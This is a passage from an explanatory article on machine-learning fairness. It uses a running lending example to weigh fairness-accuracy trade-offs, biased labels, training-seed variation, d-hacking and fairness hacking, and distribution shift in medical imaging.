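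$$t_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2\pi_1}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{k}{2\pi_2}.$$

Group 1 has the higher acceptance rate, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the groups' shares of all applicants, and a larger $k$ means a smaller gap. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and $k = 0.06$, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.425. The smaller group's threshold moves further because accepting one more of its members narrows the gap more than rejecting one more member of the larger group does.

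Accepting someone with a 45% chance of repaying adds 0.55 expected errors, while rejecting them adds 0.45. The method estimates the thresholds on part of the data, and the error and the gap on the rest. Repeating this for many values of $k$ traces the frontier. A similar formula covers equal opportunity.

The guarantees assume that there are two groups, that the lender may use group membership, and that the soft labels are the true probabilities and don't cluster at a few values. Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on images that many people had labelled, and on the Adult income data. They compared their estimate with four existing methods, including OxonFair and the reductions approach. At the same level of unfairness, three of the four had more error than the estimated optimum. Many methods had more error than the optimum even without a fairness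 limit, so the limit doesn't cause all of their extra error.

The fourth method, MIFPO, usually had less error than the estimated optimum under demographic parity. Sharma and colleagues say this is because MIFPO calculates a different lower bound, which may be lower than any classifier can reach. That explanation is plausible, but the estimate for the income data is also less reliable than the other two because its soft labels came from a logistic regression. If that model is overconfident, the estimated error is too low, and if it misses patterns in the data, a better model could have less error than the estimated optimum.

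Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, estimate the frontier for a particular type of network. They assume that a fairness method can't make the network more accurate overall than ordinary training does, or more accurate within a group than the better of two networks, one trained on everyone and one trained on that group alone. Within those limits, they look for the true positive and true negative rates that give the highest accuracy at each permitted gap.

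Their frontier for equalised odds was almost flat, which suggests that the equalised odds gap can be closed with almost no loss of accuracy. The frontier for demographic parity fell noticeably as the limit tightened. The next table compares ordinary training with Chai and colleagues' own method, which retrains only the network's last layer. The equalised odds gap is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

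| Data | Limit on | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, ordinary | Gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Equalised odds | 65.6% | 63.9% | 38.9 | 1.0 |
| Adult | Equalised odds | 85.2% | 83.5% | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| CelebA | Equalised odds | 82.7% | 81.5% | 26.4 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | Demographic parity | 65.6% | 64.2% | 22.9 | 1.3 |
| Adult | Demographic parity | 85.2% | 83.6% | 17.7 | 3.0 |
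| CelebA | Demographic parity | 82.7% | 81.2% | 18.6 | 2.9 |

The retrained networks lost 1.1 to 1.7 points of accuracy under either limit. Five existing methods lost 1.0 to 3.2 points under equalised odds and mostly left larger gaps. If the flat frontier is right, nearly all of that loss comes from the methods rather than from the fairness requirement.

There is reason to doubt it, because the caps are loose. Candidate A classifies 86.4% of group 1 and 85% of group 2 correctly. A model that accepted 89% of creditworthy applicants and rejected 83% of the others in both groups would have the same accuracies and no equalised odds gap, so Chai's caps allow it. But A's scores can't produce those rates. In group 2, accepting even 80% of the creditworthy applicants means accepting 17.5% of the others, which is already more than the 17% that model would accept. The flat curve may therefore partly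 reflect rates that no network could reach. If the most accurate rule has an equal opportunity gap, closing it always reduces accuracy under Sharma's assumptions.

Chai and colleagues also prove that if base rates differ, a model with no parity gap and no equalised odds gap can be no more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. For the 1,000 applicants in the theorem example, that limit is 58%, which the lender could reach by rejecting everyone. How much accuracy a lender must give up for fairness therefore depends on which fairness measure it uses.

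### Where the cost was small

Most real models are below the frontier, and several studies have measured what happens when developers try to make them fairer. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) uses four problems in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or places. Three came from the researchers' own work with governments, and the fourth used public data.

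| Problem | Groups compared | p-value for change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | Race and ethnicity | 0.84 |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose | Neighbourhood income | 0.47 |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | Over-age students and others | 0.71 |
| Help for school funding requests, United States | School poverty | 0.83 |

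Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who really were at risk, and fairness by the ratio of the groups' true positive rates. Before any adjustment, the disparities were large. In the Kansas problem, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group using one period's data and tested the thresholds on a later period. Fairness improved substantially, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every problem.

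High p-values don't prove there was no loss, and some problems had only a few test periods. But a loss of less than a point is small compared with the disparities removed.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists help keep the loss of accuracy small. The organisation selects only the people with the highest scores, so those just above and just below the cut-off are about equally likely to need help. Suppose a list of 500 swaps 40 people from one group for 40 from another. If 60% of the people removed and 55% of those added need help, the list loses two correct selections, or 0.4 percentage points of precision. The loss would be larger if the model was much less accurate for one group, or if the organisation could help many more people and had to go further down the list. Because the list has a fixed length, one group can gain places only if the other loses them, even when precision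 stays the same.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, May 2026) found even less conflict in property tax. US counties tax homes according to their estimated value. The estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes tend to pay too large a share of the tax. The study used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 to test whether more accurate estimates would also be fairer.

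One experiment compared models that used three property characteristics with models that used all available characteristics. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. Another experiment added census data about the neighbourhood to the counties' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

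A model with little information makes estimates close to the average, so it might value a \$100,000 home at \$130,000 and a \$500,000 home at \$450,000. More information corrects both errors, which makes the valuations more accurate and fairer. But greater accuracy doesn't guarantee greater fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct valuations that are too high, but mostly for expensive homes, so they can make valuations more accurate overall and less fair.

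These results don't show that a model can meet a fairness limit without losing accuracy. Smith and colleagues added information, which moves the frontier, and compared the results with simple models or current practice. Their measure of fairness compares valuations with sale prices, so a perfectly accurate valuation counts as perfectly fair. They acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work close to the frontier. For a lender, the lesson is to check whether better data would help both groups before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

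### Where the cost was real

*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) did find that accuracy dropped visibly under large fairness penalties, though it stayed fairly stable under small and moderate ones. The study trained models with increasing penalties on four standard datasets. The results for the small German Credit dataset were erratic.

A measured loss of accuracy can also be larger than the loss fairness causes. Narla calculates the accuracy lost to group thresholds by subtracting the adjusted model's accuracy from the original model's, but part of that difference comes from a change of objective. The original models used the standard threshold, which suits accuracy. The adjusted thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. If only 10% of cases are positive, balanced accuracy gives each of them nine times the weight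 of a negative case, so the best thresholds accept many more people and accuracy would fall even with no fairness limit. To isolate the effect of fairness, Narla would have to compare thresholds chosen for the same objective with and without the limit.

Even so, Relman Colfax's experience with credit models, described earlier, suggests that lenders do face trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. This is consistent with the small accuracy losses in public policy, because a lender with a well-tuned model and thousands of approvals to make has less room to improve fairness without losing accuracy than an agency choosing 500 people from a much larger group.

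### When the labels are biased

All these studies measure accuracy against recorded labels, and the labels can be wrong in ways that disadvantage one group. Suppose 50 of 100 job applicants in a group are qualified, but prejudiced managers recorded 20 of the 50 as unqualified. One model copies the managers and accepts 30 people. Another accepts exactly the 50 qualified applicants. Measured against the managers' labels, the first model is 100% accurate and the second is 80% accurate, even though the second judges every applicant correctly.

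| Model | Accuracy against records | True accuracy | Measured TPR | True TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 100% | 80% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Accepts the qualified | 80% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The better model seems to lose 20 points of accuracy when measured against the records. The equal opportunity gap doesn't correct this, because it uses the same labels. Both models accept everyone recorded as qualified, so both appear to treat the group perfectly. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so it would at least show the difference in acceptance rates.

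Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, showed this reversal in simulated data based on the COMPAS reoffending records. They generated unbiased labels, corrupted some to disadvantage one group, and trained models that enforced parity to different degrees. The fairer models were less accurate when tested on the corrupted labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones.

The simulation assumed that the true labels were independent of group membership. This "we're all equal" assumption favours parity. It doesn't guarantee the result, though, because a model that decides at random also satisfies parity. Wick and colleagues accept that enforcing parity can reduce accuracy when the groups really differ, and that their conclusions don't apply in that case.

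*How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the simulation and finds that the results also depend on the kind of bias. In selection bias, the labels are right but the sample is unrepresentative, for example because it includes too few successful people from one group. Reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight than others, dealt with selection bias but not with biased labels.

Evidence from real people is scarcer because researchers rarely have both biased and unbiased labels for the same cases. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, created a dataset with both from records of high school students. The fair label is whether a student passed an exam. The biased label comes from volunteers who read a description of each student and estimated how well the student had done. Their estimates were biased against men. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*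 (2023) reports that some methods that did well in conventional tests did not predict the fair labels well.

*ABCFair* (2024) used the school data to compare several fairness methods trained on the biased labels. Accuracy fell as fairness rose when measured against those labels, but the two rose together when measured against the fair labels. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the fair ones. This is a single dataset with bias produced in an experiment, and exam results may have their own biases. Still, it shows that a developer who picks the model with the smallest apparent loss of accuracy may pick the one that best reproduces the bias in the labels.

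The lender in the running example bases its labels on repayment, which leaves less room for a manager's prejudice. But as Laufer and colleagues point out, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and even then it can take years. If past managers turned away good applicants from group 2, the records can't show that those people would have repaid.

### Settling the question for one project

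Whether a lender must give up accuracy to be fairer depends on its data, its fairness measure and how small a gap it wants, so it can't settle the question by citing either set of studies. It can, however, put limits on how much accuracy it would lose.

The labels are the first thing to check, because errors in them undermine every later comparison. An employer could have several assessors review a random sample of past applications without seeing names or the original decisions. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject and see who repays. If the apparent loss of accuracy shrinks or reverses on the better labels, the original trade-off was at least partly an artefact of the old ones.

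Any fairer model the lender finds sets an upper limit on the accuracy it must give up to be that fair. Group thresholds closed candidate A's equal opportunity gap and lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.85, so the lender needn't lose more than one percentage point of accuracy to close the gap, if the law allows those thresholds. Retraining, searching among equally accurate models or using better data might lower that limit. If one of these produces a model as accurate as A with a smaller gap, the lender need not give up any accuracy unless it wants an even smaller gap.

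An estimate of the best achievable frontier gives an upper limit on the accuracy that a search can reach. If the estimate puts the highest possible accuracy without a gap at 0.855, no amount of searching will find a model that closes the gap and loses less than half a point of accuracy. To make this estimate, the lender would need probabilities that are well calibrated in each group, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.70 repay. It can't get these probabilities by asking many people to label the same case, as researchers can with images.

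The accuracy the lender must still give up lies between the two limits. If the limits are far apart, the lender has a reason to keep looking for a better model. If they are close, the trade-off is real for this data and this measure, and the lender has to decide whether the gain in fairness is worth the lost accuracy. Either way, it needs enough validation data to distinguish differences this small from noise.

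## Can a validation set tell the candidates apart?

The lender has measured candidate B's gap at 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.07. A larger validation set would shrink that margin, but it would not remove the variation that comes from training. Retraining the model with a new seed produces a different model, possibly with a different true gap. A lender who will deploy one of the finished candidates can mostly ignore this variation, because each candidate has a fixed true gap that more data would reveal. But a single run of a method or value of $\lambda$ may be unusual, so a lender who wants to know which method or value is fairer has to take the variation into account.

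### Gaps that change from one epoch to the next

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network 50 times to predict high incomes from US census data, each time for 300 epochs (passes through the training data). They measured the fairness gap between men and women as the average of the differences in true and false positive rates. After about 100 epochs, the F1 score, a measure of overall performance, was stable, but the fairness gap kept swinging widely, even between consecutive epochs.

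They varied one source of randomness at a time to find the cause. When 50 runs had different starting parameters but used the data in the same order, their gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the runs had the same starting parameters but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The contrast was much the same on an employment dataset and the CelebA photographs.

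The swings come mostly from the groups with the fewest examples. High-earning women were the rarest group in the training data, and they were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their prediction change at least once after epoch 100. A few changed predictions can shift a small group's rate substantially while barely affecting the overall score.

The most recent training data had the most influence. Ganesh and colleagues fed other, fully trained models the batches that had preceded the smallest gap on the validation data. Within one epoch, those models' gaps on test data also settled at a low value. Batches from the worst epoch raised the gaps. So the swings were real differences between checkpoints, not just noise in the validation set.

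Reordering the training examples, without adding or removing any, could also produce a chosen gap. In one order, the last part of an epoch had equal numbers of women with high and low incomes. One epoch in this order made an ordinary model about as fair as established fairness methods did. An order with three low earners for every high earner among the women made the gap worse than in ordinary training. Overall performance changed little in either case. A dishonest developer could use this to widen a gap, and an auditor who checked only the dataset and the overall score would miss it.

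The last checkpoint is therefore an arbitrary choice for a developer. Measuring the gap at many late checkpoints requires no extra training, and Ganesh and colleagues found that 50 checkpoints from one run covered about the same range of gaps as 50 separate runs. The best checkpoint was also about as good as the best run. They used the same test data to find the best gaps and to report them, so some of the apparent gain is luck. That share was probably small with roughly 39,000 people in the income test set, but it would be much larger with the lender's 200 creditworthy applicants from group 2.

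Retraining after the choice also loses whatever the choice gained. In the procedure from the first section, the final training run uses the data in a new order, so its gap may differ from the one that made the chosen $\lambda$ look best. Averaging the gap over many late checkpoints for each $\lambda$ gives a fairer comparison.

### Results for language models

In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9b, an open language model, by asking for the gender of people in sentences where a pronoun gives the answer. After about 80,000 training steps, the model became better and more confident at answering "male" than "female". Stopping training at that point would have reduced the gap between the two answers on their error measure from 0.73 to 0.05, and lowered accuracy on a word prediction test by 1.7%.

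The divergence continued after that point, which makes it more convincing than a dip at a single checkpoint. But Patel and colleagues studied only one training run and one kind of bias. The five seeds they used for each test changed only the order of the answer options in the prompt. They also chose the stopping point using the same prompts on which they reported the gain, so another run with a different data order might have a different best checkpoint, or none as good.

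Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tested the effect of the seed directly in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted a speech language model with 460 hours of recordings, varying the seed and how much the model compresses the audio. Their main measure was the difference in word error rate between the best- and worst-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall rate. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation.

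The usual checks did not show how much the results varied with the random seed. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the error rates of six seeds were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a separate collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the held-out recordings did worst. The error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while the conventional 95% interval for one run was only 1.76 points wide.

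Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. This made the interval for a single run nine times narrower but left the spread between seeds almost unchanged. More varied training data helped more than the larger test set. The seed mattered more than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of training data, but in only six with 960 hours. Training for three epochs instead of one increased the spread. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that two single runs on 460 hours must differ by more than 0.30 on the main measure to exceed the variation between seeds, though this figure is rough because it comes from six seeds.

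Researchers rarely run such checks on large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which tested cognitive biases with three seeds, attributes this to the cost of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied the seed and found variation between runs of about twice the usual error bar, but it did not measure fairness between groups.

One training run may be enough to detect a large difference in fairness between models, but not the differences of a few points that often decide between candidates. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) trained a Llama model three times on each of two datasets. Its bias measure averaged 0.27 for one dataset and −0.11 for the other, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.024. That measure averages over 24 social groups and describes the model's internal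 state, so it is probably steadier than a gap in decisions between two groups. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a difference in fairness between models, averaged over ten tasks, also lasted through most of training.

### The best of many noisy gaps

As a lender compares more candidates, the smallest measured gap tends to shrink, even if the candidates are all equally unfair. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true gap of 0.10, and the lender measures each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.036, as for B. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 0.03 on average. If the lender requires a gap of at most 0.05, there is an 82% chance that at least one candidate will appear to qualify, even though all their true gaps are too large.

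In practice the errors are not independent, because the lender measures every candidate on the same applicants. If the validation set happens to contain unusually strong applicants from group 2, every candidate's gap looks too small. This shared error does not help one candidate beat another, so the winner gains less from luck. With a correlation of $\rho$ between any two errors, the average smallest gap is

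$$0.10 - 0.036\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the average largest value among $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws it is 1.87.

| Candidates | Smallest measured gap, independent errors | Smallest measured gap, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.055 |

The correlation roughly halves the optimism. The winner's score also still contains the shared error, so a lender can rank the candidates correctly and still misjudge how fair the best one is.

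### Comparing two candidates on the same applicants

Candidates A and B have measured gaps of 0.18 and 0.10, and their separate intervals overlap. If the lender had tested them on different applicants, the difference of 0.08 would have a margin of error of 0.10 and could easily be chance. As in the Upstart dispute, testing both on the same applicants gives a much more precise comparison. The standard error of the difference is then

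$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{q_1-d_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{q_2-d_2^2}{n_2}},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of creditworthy applicants in group $g$, $q_g$ is the share of them on whom the models disagree, and $d_g$ is the difference between the models' true positive rates.

Suppose A and B disagree about 40 creditworthy applicants in group 1, of whom A accepts 24 and B accepts 16. In group 2 they disagree about 26, of whom A accepts 6 and B accepts 20. The difference between the two models' gaps is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.026 and a margin of error of 0.05, so the lender can conclude that B's gap is smaller. The five candidates form ten pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons widens the margin to 0.074, which is still less than 0.08.

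The lender therefore knows that B is fairer than A without knowing B's gap precisely. That is enough to choose between the two, but not to promise a regulator that B's gap is below some limit.

### D-hacking

Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), show how selection can reverse a ranking. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. In their first experiment, they trained four kinds of model on 2,754 mortgage records from Boston (the HMDA dataset), using Fairlearn to reduce the demographic parity gap between men and women. They repeated this on ten random splits, each with 80% training data and 20% test data.

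| Model | Average accuracy | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 92.76% | 10.61% | 12.79% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 20.08% | 6.74% |
| Random forest | 94.03% | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| Support vector machine | 91.65% | 9.01% | 8.40% |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, but it looked the fairest on the split in the last column. Similarly, in the experiment with neural networks, the network with the largest average gap (10.78%) had the smallest gap of the four on one split (0.69%).

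The last column shows the split on which logistic regression did best, so the table does not show how often a single split would mislead a lender. Each split also changed both the training and test data, which mixes training variation with measurement noise. On the German Credit data, logistic regression again had the largest gap on average but the smallest on one split. But the four averages there were all between 8.1% and 9.3%, on test sets of 200 people, so it is doubtful that logistic regression really was the least fair.

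Noise also inflates these averages, because the gap is recorded as positive whichever group is ahead. A model with no true gap and a standard error of 0.036 would have an average measured gap of about 0.03.

D-hacking can be accidental, as when a developer tests on one split and picks logistic regression, or deliberate, as when a company tries ten splits and reports only the best to keep its preferred model or avoid a longer search. The published figure would be the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell which happened without a record of every split. Courts usually require people who allege disparate impact to show that a disparity is more than chance. Black and colleagues argue that companies claiming to be fair should meet a similar standard, which seems reasonable because the company has the data and chooses the test.

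### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe a related abuse in which someone keeps the same model and searches through groups or fairness measures instead. They demonstrate it on US medical survey data, with a model that predicts patients' use of health care. For race, eight of 12 fairness measures indicated bias against Black people and the other four indicated bias against white people, so someone could support either conclusion by choosing a single measure to report.

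The survey also has 134 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone is widowed. If the model had no real gap on any of them, tests at the 5% level would still flag about seven. The Bonferroni correction guards against this, but a company could also use it to hide a real racial gap by testing many attributes that nobody cares about. The equal opportunity gap by race was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After the correction for 134 attributes, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4 and the gap was no longer significant.

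Meding and Hagendorff recommend naming the sensitive attributes and justifying the fairness measure before analysing the data. Doing so limits both abuses, because the correction then has to cover only the groups that matter.

### Why estimated frontiers are too optimistic

Candidates are on the frontier because of their validation scores, so the frontier has the same problem as the smallest of 20 gaps. A mediocre candidate can get onto it through a lucky accuracy score or a lucky gap. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the Gap* that one frontier model can then dominate another on test data. Even if they all stay on the frontier, they may change order, so the model chosen for its accuracy is less accurate than the one chosen for the other measure.

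Researchers tuned a random forest and a linear model on the German Credit data, using precision and recall as the two measures. For each validation frontier, they calculated the area it covers, where larger is better, and then two areas for the same models on test data. The lower test area is the result if users pick the frontier models that turn out worst. The higher one includes only the models that are still undominated on the test data, which users could not have identified in advance.

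| Settings tried | Random forest, validation | Random forest, test | Linear model, validation | Linear model, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565–0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597–0.599 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597–0.613 | 0.594 | 0.563–0.580 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606–0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586–0.599 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572–0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564–0.592 |

Trying 500 settings for the linear model instead of 50 enlarged the validation frontier by 9%, but both test figures fell. For the random forest, trying 500 settings instead of 200 raised the higher test figure and lowered the other, so the extra search helped only users who happened to pick well. Feurer and colleagues used validation and test sets of about 200 people each and did not measure fairness. Fairness gaps are usually noisier than precision and recall, so a fairness frontier built from so little data would probably be less reliable on test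 data.

Limited training data causes a different problem, because the models themselves fall short of the best possible frontier. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Fallah and colleagues bound this shortfall for linear models that predict a number, such as income, for two groups. Each point on their frontier is the pair of average squared errors for the two groups, and a weight sets how much each group counts. With high probability, the distance between the fitted model's true errors and those of the best model is at most

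$$C\left(\sqrt{r_1}+\sqrt{r_2}+r_1+r_2\right), \qquad r_g = \frac{d+\log(8/\delta)}{n_g},$$

for every weight at once. Here $d$ is the number of input variables, $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$, and a smaller $\delta$ makes the guarantee more certain. With enough data the square roots dominate, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data from both groups. If the training data had 800 people from one group and 200 from the other, the smaller group would contribute two thirds of the sum of the square roots.

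Because the bound covers every weight, a lender can choose a weight after looking at the fitted models without losing the guarantee. But the constant $C$ depends on facts about the population that the lender doesn't know, so the lender can't use the bound to calculate how far a particular model is from the frontier. The bound also concerns how well the models were trained, and doesn't make estimates from a validation set more precise.

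The same paper helps explain why the gap between groups can move while overall performance stays stable. Near the best model for a given weight, a small estimation error raises one group's error and lowers the other's, and these changes nearly cancel in the weighted total. The loss in the total is inversely proportional to the amount of data, but the shift between groups is inversely proportional only to its square root, so ten times as much data would cut the loss about tenfold and the shift about threefold. A lender who stops collecting data once overall accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the gap between groups has settled.

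### Which remedies help

Repeated splits are the easiest remedy when comparing methods. Ten splits would have revealed the problem with logistic regression on the mortgage data. They are less useful for judging one finished model, because each split requires training a new one. The splits also reuse the same people, so ten of them provide much less information than ten separate datasets. If the candidates are already trained, the lender does better to test them all on every applicant kept out of training.

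Averaging several models or checkpoints should reduce training variation, because one model's unlucky data order matters less. SWAD, which had the best worst-group results in the medical imaging benchmark, works this way. But as Black and colleagues note, researchers developed many of these methods to stabilise predictions in general, not fairness. Averaging also can't help if the typical model has a large gap. The lender should measure the averaged model as a new candidate, because its gap may differ from the average gap of the models it combines.

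Confidence intervals on the frontier would stop a manager from reading too much into the curve. They need to allow for the number of candidates, since separate 95% intervals are too narrow to cover all the candidates at once. Covering all five lending candidates together widens B's margin from 0.07 to 0.09. In 2023, Meding and Hagendorff knew of no standard fairness package that calculated confidence intervals by default.

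Scoring the chosen model once on a separate test set removes the optimistic bias from its score. In the example with 20 identical candidates, the winner's gap would average 0.03 on the validation set and 0.10 on the test set. The test result is still noisy, and the test set takes applicants that the lender could have used to choose between candidates. If the lender split its 1,000 creditworthy applicants equally between the two sets, the standard error of B's gap would rise from 0.036 to 0.051 in each. If the lender dislikes the test result and chooses another candidate, the test set becomes a second validation set, and the lender needs new data for an unbiased final figure.

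Registering the rule in advance is the best defence against deliberate selection, though it doesn't reduce noise. The lender would name the groups, the fairness measure, the splits and the selection rule before seeing any results, and report every analysis it ran. But a company that already has the data could run the analysis secretly and register the rule afterwards. Black and colleagues therefore also suggest that regulators test models on data the company has never seen. The regulator would have to replace that data regularly, because companies that submit many models can gradually learn what passes.

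The rule should also cover cases where the data can't separate two candidates. A lender could treat their gaps as tied unless a comparison on the same applicants shows a clear difference, and break ties by choosing the model that rejects fewer creditworthy people. If B and C tied, the lender would choose B, which rejects fewer creditworthy people in both groups.

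## Does a choice made on validation data hold in deployment?

A larger validation set makes a measured gap more precise, but only for the population it came from. If the lender's future applicants differ from that population, the estimate is precise but doesn't describe the people the model will score. This difference, called distribution shift, is common because developers choose models on old records and then use them in later years and often in other places.

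### Four kinds of shift

In their paper on d-hacking, Black and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift. The table shows how each would affect the two fairness gaps if nothing else changed.

| Kind of shift | Example | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift: the groups' shares change | More applicants come from group 2 | Stays the same | Stays the same |
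| Label shift: base rates change | Fewer people in group 2 would repay | Stays the same | Can change |
| Covariate shift: the mix of applicants changes | More applicants have short credit histories | Can change | Can change |
| Concept drift: the same features predict something different | A short history stops being a sign of risk | Can change | Stays the same |

A change in the groups' shares does not change either gap, because each gap compares rates calculated within each group. It can still change overall accuracy and the gap for another characteristic. For example, a younger set of applicants can widen the gap between men and women.

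Label shift can change the parity gap while leaving the equal opportunity gap the same. In the earlier figures for candidate A, a third of group 2's applicants would repay, and A's parity gap is 0.25. If that share falls to a fifth while A still accepts 62% of those who would repay and 3.5% of those who would not, group 2's acceptance rate drops from 23% to 15%. The parity gap grows to 0.33, but the equal opportunity gap stays at 0.18. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that, for a fixed model, some fairness measures hold exactly under this kind of shift and others can drift.

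A change within one group can open a gap that did not appear in validation. Suppose candidate C accepts 80% of creditworthy applicants with long credit histories and 40% of those with short ones, in both groups. The lender then expands into a region where short histories are more common in group 2.

| Where | Group 2, long history | Group 2, short history | Accepted by C | TPR, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
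| Validation set | 135 | 65 | 134 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| New region | 80 | 120 | 112 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Group 1 is the same in both places, with a TPR of 0.71. If candidate B accepts 69% of group 2's creditworthy applicants regardless of their history, its gap is 0.10 in both places. A lender who chose C to keep the gap below 0.05 would therefore have done better in the new region with B.

Several shifts usually happen at once. A recession changes who applies, how many would repay and which features predict repayment. The first table treats each shift separately, so it can help identify causes but can't reliably predict the combined effect.

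### Outcomes and groups the lender cannot see

Laufer and colleagues pointed out that validation data can also misrepresent the lender's current applicants, because only past borrowers have repayment records. Suppose past managers lent to everyone creditworthy in group 1, but in group 2 only to 100 people with long histories and 25 with short ones. C accepts 90 of those 125, so group 2's measured TPR is 0.72, slightly above group 1's. The real gap of 0.04 does not appear in the data, because the creditworthy people C rejects most often are mostly missing from it.

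*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) gives conditions under which the best possible model for the selected people is also the best for everyone, even though outcomes are missing for the rest. This holds, for example, when selection depended only on the model's inputs and group membership, and the inputs predict the outcome equally well in every group. Even then, error rates measured on past borrowers may be wrong for the full population, because the model's average performance can differ between the two.

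After deployment, the lender can measure the parity gap immediately, because the calculation needs only decisions and group labels. Measuring the equal opportunity gap also requires knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid. If the lender has no group labels in the new region, it can't measure either gap.

### Chest X-rays in other hospitals

The largest direct test of whether fairness carries over to new data comes from medicine. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training algorithms, 12 hyperparameter settings and three seeds. They then tested them on five other datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

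The fairness measure was how much more often a model missed illness in one group than in another. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups in the Boston data was as large as 30 percentage points. Several fairness methods nearly closed such gaps with little loss of AUC, so a developer who looked only at the Boston data would have thought the problem was solved.

Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, in all 16 combinations of task and grouping. Fairness carried over much less reliably. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but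 below 0.5 in three more.

The frontier did not carry over reliably either. Models on the Boston frontier for detecting an enlarged heart, with patients grouped by race, were often not on the frontier for the outside data. A manager who chose a model from the Boston frontier could have ended up with a dominated one.

Yang and colleagues found that one new gap opened because a model's performance fell further for women than for men. The model, trained on the Californian data to recognise healthy X-rays, wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate there (a gap of 0.1 points). In Boston, that error rate was 3.9 points higher for women but only 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

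### Choosing the model that encodes the least about the group

Yang and colleagues then asked how a hospital should choose a model when it has only its own data. They kept models whose AUC was close to the best ordinarily trained model's, and compared eight selection rules on 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping. For each combination, they calculated how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was than the smallest gap available. A hospital could have identified that smallest gap only with the outside data.

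Two rules that picked the model encoding the least demographic information did better on average than picking the model with the smallest fairness gap on the home data. Encoding was measured much as Lohaus and colleagues did, by how well a simple classifier could predict the patient's group from the network's internal features. Among the training algorithms, DANN, an adversarial method for removing group information, had the smallest average gap on data from elsewhere.

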